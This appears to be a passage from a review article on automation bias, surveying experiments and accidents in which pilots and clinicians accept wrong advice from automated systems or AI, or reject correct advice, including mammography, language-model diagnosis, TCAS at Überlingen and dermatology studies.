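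Time pressure also matters. In another experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who met conflicting indications took longer and checked more information before deciding what was wrong, as calibrated sceptics would. But when they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A single acceptance rate for pilots would hide this difference between unhurried periods, such as cruise, and hurried ones, such as the minutes after take-off.

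Trained crews can also miss contradictory information on real flights. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. Its pilots had apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their setting of "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot was following the crew's instructions, so this was not a case of wrong advice, but the crew didn't notice that the aircraft was not doing what they intended. Accidents can't show how common this error is, because when a crew corrects a wrong setting in time, usually nobody investigates.

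## Do clinicians accept wrong advice from AI?

Much as in the experiment with the false fire message, researchers give clinicians wrong advice, along with evidence that could show it is wrong, and count how many follow the advice. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had supplied. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next.

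The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
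| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap presumably reflects help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. They also chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms with a right suggestion, so they were not following the AI blindly.

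### What a staged error rate can show

The researchers chose to make the system wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. At that rate, an inexperienced radiologist would get a wrong suggestion and then choose a wrong category on about 24% of mammograms. If the system were wrong on 3% of mammograms and she behaved the same way, this would happen on 2.4% of them.

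She might behave differently, though. In the experiment, as in the flight simulators, errors were far more common than in real work and nobody was at risk, so it could understate or overstate the problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

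Results from real screening are more favourable. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). Radiologists in the trial may still have followed some wrong advice, but if so, the benefit of AI support outweighed the harm.

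### Cancers that the software missed

A screening system also gives wrong advice when it marks nothing on a mammogram that shows a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (2026) reports a test of this with ten readers from the British National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

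This study has the unaided baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked, and the AI made the errors itself. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. So at least some of these omission errors happened because readers searched less, as the human-factors view predicts, and not because they saw a suspicious area and dismissed it because of the AI.

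The researchers chose difficult mammograms. Of the 60, 40 showed cancer and the AI was wrong on 28. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that only about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer, and that readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes rarer. Both detection rates would therefore probably be lower in a clinic, and nobody knows whether the gap between them would be as wide.

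### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Unlike a mark on an image, or the lack of one, a language model's diagnosis can come with reasons, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from Lahore in 2025, that tested how doctors respond to such advice.

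A randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

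Under a plan registered before the trial, physicians in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) named three possible diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who did not know which advice a participant had received graded all of these responses.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
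|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the likeliest diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of each planted error. If they cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points in each case where they appeared. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores fell by about 33 points per flawed case.

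The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone. The gap between the groups combines the help one group got from good advice with the harm the other suffered from bad advice. If the physicians had scored 80% on their own, for instance, good advice would have added about 5 points and the mixture of good and bad advice would have taken away about 7. If they had scored 73%, the mixture would have done no net harm.

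In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median score by only two points. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of the gap was harm from the wrong advice. This evidence is indirect, because Goh and colleagues tested different doctors on different cases.

The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the harm. (In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers tested a remedy on 72 physicians who had also had AI training.)

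### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Laura Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. A doctor who hears a confident wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague may also stop looking for another. If the Lahore trial showed only this effect, "automation bias" is a misleading name for it, because the doctors were susceptible to wrong advice in general.

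To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give doctors the same mix of right and wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. A third group would get no advice. If the wrong advice caused more errors under the AI label, doctors would be more easily misled by AI than by people. Comparing both groups with the third would show how many errors the wrong advice caused in total.

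Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already used most of this design, but with chest X-rays instead of written cases. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight X-rays each, with a short history and a suggested diagnosis for every X-ray. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight, but half of the participants thought they came from an AI and half thought they came from an experienced radiologist.

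Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists were right about 90% of the time when the advice was right and 50% when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 75% and 38%. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but it still misled them when it was wrong.

This is good support for the objection, with two reservations. First, changing the label tests only the effect of what doctors believe about the source. Real colleagues hesitate, answer questions and change their minds, and doctors usually consult them after looking at the case themselves, so a doctor might catch a real colleague's mistake more easily than the same mistake in print. Second, the label can matter in other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a follow-up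 with the same materials in which all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. One possible reason is that they never saw the AI make a mistake.

Even if Zwaan and colleagues are right, the harm to patients is the same. The objection matters more for the remedy, since warning doctors about AI in particular may do little if they would accept the same mistake from anyone. Software can also give advice on every case, whereas a doctor asks a colleague about a few, so a tendency to accept wrong advice from any source will do more damage as advice becomes more common.

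### Recoveries that contradicted the AI

The participants in those experiments had to find the errors by reading the case themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead showed 223 physicians what happened to each patient. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and were told that an AI had classified half as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

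Both kinds of patient responded identically, so the classification was worthless. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well. In the second it did nothing, though most patients recovered anyway. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each kind of patient.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
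| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, how often they gave the drug did not depend significantly on their general attitudes to AI or on how reliable they thought this AI was.

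By following the labels, the physicians also left themselves few untreated patients to compare with treated ones, and they needed that comparison to discover that the drug was useless. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated. The drug's ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients in both experiments. This suggests that many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and gave little weight to recoveries without it.

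The AI's labels explain the difference of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient, but not all of the physicians' error. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the experiments had no group without labels to show how strongly these physicians would have done so. The result also fits Zwaan's objection, because the researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study of lay people that did not present the classification as the work of an AI.

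Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Sixty patients is also a small sample. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so a difference of 10 or 15 points between the two groups' recovery rates could easily arise by chance. A physician who assumed that the hospital had tested the classification could reasonably have kept some faith in it. The high ratings for a drug that did nothing are much harder to defend.

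### Right judgements that AI overturned

The figures so far describe what clinicians do when the advice is wrong. A hospital may care more about how often the AI turns a right judgement into a wrong one across all its cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

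An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to an incorrect estimate. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a correct one. Although the harmful changes slightly outnumbered the helpful ones, the experts' estimates were closer to the true value on average with the AI than without it.

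The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of *wrong* advice that overturned a correct judgement must be higher. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, for example, that share would be about a third. But people who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks often give a different answer. Some of the 38 assessments might have crossed 25% without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

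*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) shows that clinicians may accept wrong advice from AI. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear, and 46 changed from correct to incorrect after they saw the AI's output. In 33 of these, the AI's output had matched the correct first diagnosis. It differed from the correct diagnosis in only 13, or 1% of all diagnoses.

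#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues limited the experts to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The number of overturned judgements was 19 of 280 both with and without the time limit. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

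There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. This may have been reasonable, because their unaided estimates were less accurate when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown on each image is unlike the pressure of a long list of cases.

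### Error rate, other evidence and experience

The experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what clinicians could check it against.

| Study | Wrong advice | What clinicians could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 right suggestions | The mammogram |
| *Automation bias in action* | 28 of 60 mammograms | The mammogram |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 written cases | The case and reference sources |
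| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | The X-ray and a short history |
| Vinas and colleagues | Uninformative labels for all 60 patients | Each patient's recovery |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | The tissue image |

In all of these experiments, the advice was wrong about a quarter of the time or more. Clinicians still accepted some of the wrong advice despite the frequent errors, perhaps because most couldn't find out afterwards which advice had been wrong. None of the experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how the same clinicians would respond to advice that was wrong only once in a hundred cases.

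The harm from accepting AI advice does depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the ear study, where the AI was usually right, clinicians corrected 384 of their mistakes after seeing its output and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, a ratio of about eight to one. The pathology experts, whose AI was much less reliable, corrected 29 mistakes and abandoned 38 correct diagnoses. The results of *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) appear to fall between these two. Junior physicians who classified deposits in neck arteries with a language model's help changed 4.1% of their readings from right to wrong, but their most common mistake fell from 88 readings to 21.

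Having other evidence available didn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. A radiologist can check a suggestion only by rereading the mammogram, and if it was hard to read the first time, a second look may not show whether the suggestion is right. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), pathologists classified liver cancers with and without AI.

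| | Accuracy alone | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest cases | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

Wrong advice did more damage on the hardest cases, where the pathologists could rely less on their own reading. The AI may also have erred on cases that were difficult for everyone. If so, the pathologists would have done worse on those cases even without its advice, and the table exaggerates the harm. But difficulty can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, since the false fire message misled pilots who had clear readings to check.

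Experience helped in some studies. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, though there were only five of them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), doctors looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries on scans where an AI had marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

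The benefit is less clear in other studies. The breast-screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their detection of the cancers that the AI missed fell by 32 percentage points. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists read X-rays more accurately than the other physicians whether the advice was right or wrong, but wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same amount (40 and 38 points). In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts gave the AI's estimates less weight, but this was an average over good and bad estimates, so it could reflect blanket scepticism.

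Gaube and colleagues' results give hospitals little basis for identifying easily misled doctors and supervising them more closely. In their study, 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Each figure is close to the 25% expected if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled.

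## Do professionals reject correct advice, and can they tell it from wrong advice?

Professionals can do as much harm by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice. The best-known case in aviation is a collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, late on 1 July 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

A Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, most of them schoolchildren, was on a collision course at 36,000 feet with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flown by two pilots. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, usually a climb for one and a descent for the other. The instruction each crew receives is called a *resolution advisory*.

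A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations that night, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

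The Tupolev's crew rejected correct advice from TCAS because they followed the controller's mistaken instructions. They had some reason to follow the controller. German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a controller learns that a crew is responding to one, they must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

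This rule leaves very little room for scepticism, even though TCAS often issues advisories to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Suppose only one advisory in 100 prevents a collision. Following all of them is still right if a collision is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, which it is. A pilot who uses her own judgement instead also undermines the other crew's advisory, because TCAS selects each manoeuvre on the assumption that the other aircraft will not move the same way.

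Even so, pilots often don't follow advisories as intended. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that only 13% of pilots near Boston reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

Some of the pilots who went the wrong way may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. That is a risky reason to override TCAS. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to look to their right for an aircraft coming from their left.

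### False alarms and missed alarms

Pilots also ignore warnings because earlier ones were false. In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, in his narrower sense, is assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed alarms should mainly reduce reliance.

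*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone while looking for ground targets and watching gauges for system failures. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. Others had an alarm that made four errors, either three false alarms and one miss or three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told these pilots which kind of error to expect, and tracked their eye movements.

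| Alarm | Failures noticed when busy | Time to look at the gauges when busy | Share of viewing time on the gauges when less busy | Ground targets found when less busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds | 13.0% | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds | 5.7% | 82% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds | 11.3% | 75% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4.0 seconds | 18.6% | 61% |

The results largely fit Meyer's account. When the alarm sounded, pilots whose alarm was often false took about four times as long to look at the gauges as pilots with a perfect alarm, and then took longer to check the readings before responding. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked promptly. They also watched the gauges more while the alarm was silent and seem to have found fewer ground targets as a result, though the evidence for that is weaker.

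False alarms also reduced pilots' reliance on the alarm's silence, which Meyer's account does not predict. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm, so they seem to have distrusted it in general. When busy, pilots with either imperfect alarm noticed fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. The groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

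Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) is more favourable to false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft, with an alarm that was right about 75% of the time. When the alarm was made more prone to false alarms, pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that missed conflicts were worse than false alarms, and that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss was justified.

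The pilots in this experiment could check each alarm on the traffic display, so responding more slowly may have helped them judge it. About half of their encounters involved a conflict. Conflicts are much rarer in real flight, so a similar alarm would be false far more often there. Wickens and Colcombe mention that more than half of alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems.

It can be reasonable for pilots to respond less to an alarm that is often false. But they then respond less to the real alarms too, which is blanket scepticism unless they have a quick way to check.

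### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Radiologists may use AI badly even when they don't distrust it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an AI model was more accurate than 78% of 227 radiologists but did not improve their average accuracy. The latest version of the paper, revised in November 2025, includes an analysis of why.

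The radiologists read past chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. Seeing the AI's estimates moved their own estimates closer to the AI's. Only 16% of those who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate, so algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation.

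Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the two sources using log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets independent pieces of evidence be added together. In the model that fitted best, apart from a constant,

final log-odds = 0.87 × (log-odds from her own reading) + 0.26 × (evidence from the AI)

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's result is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Weights of 1 would raise her estimate to 69%, but these weights would raise it only to about 35%.

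The radiologist's and the AI's assessments are not independent, however, because both use the same X-ray. The radiologists seemed to overlook this and count the shared evidence twice, which is the mistake that Kong and colleagues modelled. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist worse off. Her judgement still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Double counting can move it in the wrong direction, and they estimate that it did so in about 21% of assessments. This explains why the AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability but did harm when it gave an intermediate one. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be a poor remedy,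 because they would give the duplicated evidence more weight.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists with a different accuracy measure covering 15 findings. They were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. The differences were small, around half a percentage point, and not statistically significant in every subgroup. Still, the result makes sense, because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when she needs advice.

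Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied hospital scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists sometimes overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not found. In 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days of these overrides, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment may have dissolved some real clots before the second scan. Patients who had a second scan may also differ from those who did not.

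### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured rejection more directly. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions each. The dermatologists marked each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's mark beside their own, and could then change their answer. The researchers had told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images (79%).

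Dermatologists started with a wrong answer and received right advice from an AI in 1,384 cases, and they kept the wrong answer in 1,245 of them (90%). In another 569 cases, they started with a right answer and received wrong advice, and they kept the right answer in 487 (86%). So they mostly kept their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although they could have reached 79% by always following the AI.

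The dermatologists ended with the right answer in 32% of these 1,953 disagreements. They would have been right in 71% if they had always sided with the AI.

Küper and colleagues counted any mark near the middle of the scale as wrong, which makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after the AI correctly marked a lesion as malignant had taken the advice seriously, but the answer was still counted as wrong.

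The study also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but dermatologists may not. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly benign lesion if an AI called it malignant. If the AI called a seemingly malignant lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary biopsy does much less harm than a missed melanoma, but it lowers accuracy in an experiment that counts only right and wrong answers.

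Controlled studies of AI second opinions have produced results similar to Küper's. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues (2026) found in such studies that disuse was more common than over-reliance and did more damage, and that appropriate reliance was "well below chance". The dermatologists' 32% shows how that can happen. If the adviser is right in most disagreements, people who nearly always keep their own answers will do worse than chance on them.

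### Both failures by years of experience

Experience might make doctors better at rejecting wrong advice but also more likely to reject correct advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) measured both in 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants diagnosed 21 images of eardrums as normal or as showing one of two kinds of middle-ear disease. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same images in a new order with advice supposedly from an AI. The advice was correct for 18 images and wrong for three.

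Hedman and colleagues report each failure as a ratio of harmful to helpful decisions. The first two columns of figures below show these ratios converted to approximate percentages.

| Experience | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 52% | 58% | 83% | 17% |
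| Up to 5 years | 50% | 55% | 81% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 43% | 52% | 83% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 40% | 47% | 87% | 36% |

Both failures became less common with experience, so the more experienced doctors were better at telling right advice from wrong, not merely more sceptical. This trend gives some support to the competence view, but only 34 doctors had 11 or more years of experience. On the three images with wrong advice, this group's accuracy fell from 56% without the advice to 36% with it, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong advice did not mislead the group.

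Those three images were also harder than the rest. Without advice, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. The study's figures for overall accuracy with correct advice conflict, with 83% in one table but 78% when calculated from the counts in another. The higher figure fits the reported overall accuracy of 75%.

### An AI adviser that uses tools

Doctors may find it easier to accept right advice and reject wrong advice if they can see how an AI reached its answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an *agentic* AI, one that can use tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator. It compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians ranked the three models' answers to 315 cases that included medical images.

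Yan and colleagues counted a physician as trusting an answer if she ranked it first. They called this over-reliance if the answer was wrong, and they called it aversion if she ranked a right answer second or third. They report over-reliance as a percentage of wrong answers and aversion as a percentage of right answers. Readers can work out the numbers of wrong and right answers from the paper's other figures.

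| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 of 315 | 70 of 315 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 of 205 (23.9%) | 67 of 245 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first ("aversion") | 5 of 110 (4.6%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) |

Nearly all of the improvement is in aversion. The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be chance.

The aversion figures are also hard to interpret because physicians could rank only one answer first. If both versions of o3 were right and a physician preferred the one with tools, the other counted as a case of aversion even if she would have accepted its answer. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first. The break-even test does not apply because the physicians didn't have to act on any answer. The study shows that they usually preferred the agentic AI's answer when it was right, but not how often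 they would have followed it when it was wrong.

### Do professionals do better than the adviser?

The table covers the clinical experiments that give rates for rejecting both right and wrong advice, including two described earlier. It applies the break-even test, which compares a professional with someone who always follows the adviser. For most of the experiments, it counts a wrong final answer after right advice, or a right final answer after wrong advice, as a rejection.

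| Participants | Adviser's accuracy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio | Ratio needed | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 79% | 30% | 44% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 65% |
| Primary care doctors and students (Hedman and colleagues) | 86% | 17% | 25% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 75% |
| – doctors with 11 or more years | 86% | 13% | 36% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 80% |
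| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 70% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 62% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 70% | 18% | 46% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 71% |
| Radiologists (Gaube and colleagues) | 75% | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Other physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | 75% | 25% | 38% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 66% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 48% | 16% | 50% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 66% |

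The last row comes from *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations on 21 written cases. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 right ones. The 112 include 26 cases in which they did not answer in time. Participants easily outscored the AI, but more than half of its recommendations were wrong. They also scored a point for rejecting a wrong diagnosis without having to find the right one, which makes the task easier than a real diagnosis.

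Three of the eight groups passed, but one of them, a group of five very experienced radiologists, did so by only about one percentage point. Among specialists, the radiologists in Gaube's study, who were working in their own field, passed most clearly. All three groups that passed had an adviser that was right 75% of the time or less.

With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, the required ratio would be 9, and none of the groups comes close. Gaube's radiologists did best, but at their rates they would do worse than any adviser that was right more than about 83% of the time. They might behave differently with a better adviser, though its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. These results support the deficit view when advisers are very accurate and all mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, every group would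 meet the lower required ratio, even with an adviser that was right 90% of the time.

People can also have a ratio above 1 without recognising wrong advice. Someone who never looks at the advice will still "reject" a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice if her own answers are usually right. The dermatologists' first answers, before they saw any advice, would have counted as rejecting 51% of the wrong advice and 33% of the right advice, a ratio of about 1.6. After they saw it, the figures were 44% and 30%, a ratio of 1.5. Seeing the advice made them accept somewhat more of both kinds, but they showed no sign of telling them apart better.

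Choudhury's participants seemed to notice when advice was bad. Before they learned whether a recommendation was right, they trusted wrong ones about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A small doubt may not be enough to make people reject advice, especially if they have no better answer of their own.

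### Why some studies find too much acceptance and others too little

Küper's dermatologists seem too reluctant to accept AI advice, while Choudhury's nurses seem too ready to accept it. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that this may be because the dermatologists were specialists reading images in their own field, while most participants in the Choudhury study were nurses assessing short primary care cases. That probably explains some of the difference, since a dermatologist has trained judgement to compare with the AI's, whereas diagnosing such cases is not usually a nurse's main job.

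But the two groups had similar results when the advice was wrong. The dermatologists finished with a wrong answer in 56% of those cases, and Choudhury's participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations. Küper and colleagues recorded first answers, so they could tell that the dermatologists had mostly been wrong before they saw the advice, and that the AI had changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 82 cases. Choudhury and colleagues recorded no first answers, so their 50% includes both people whom the AI misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone.

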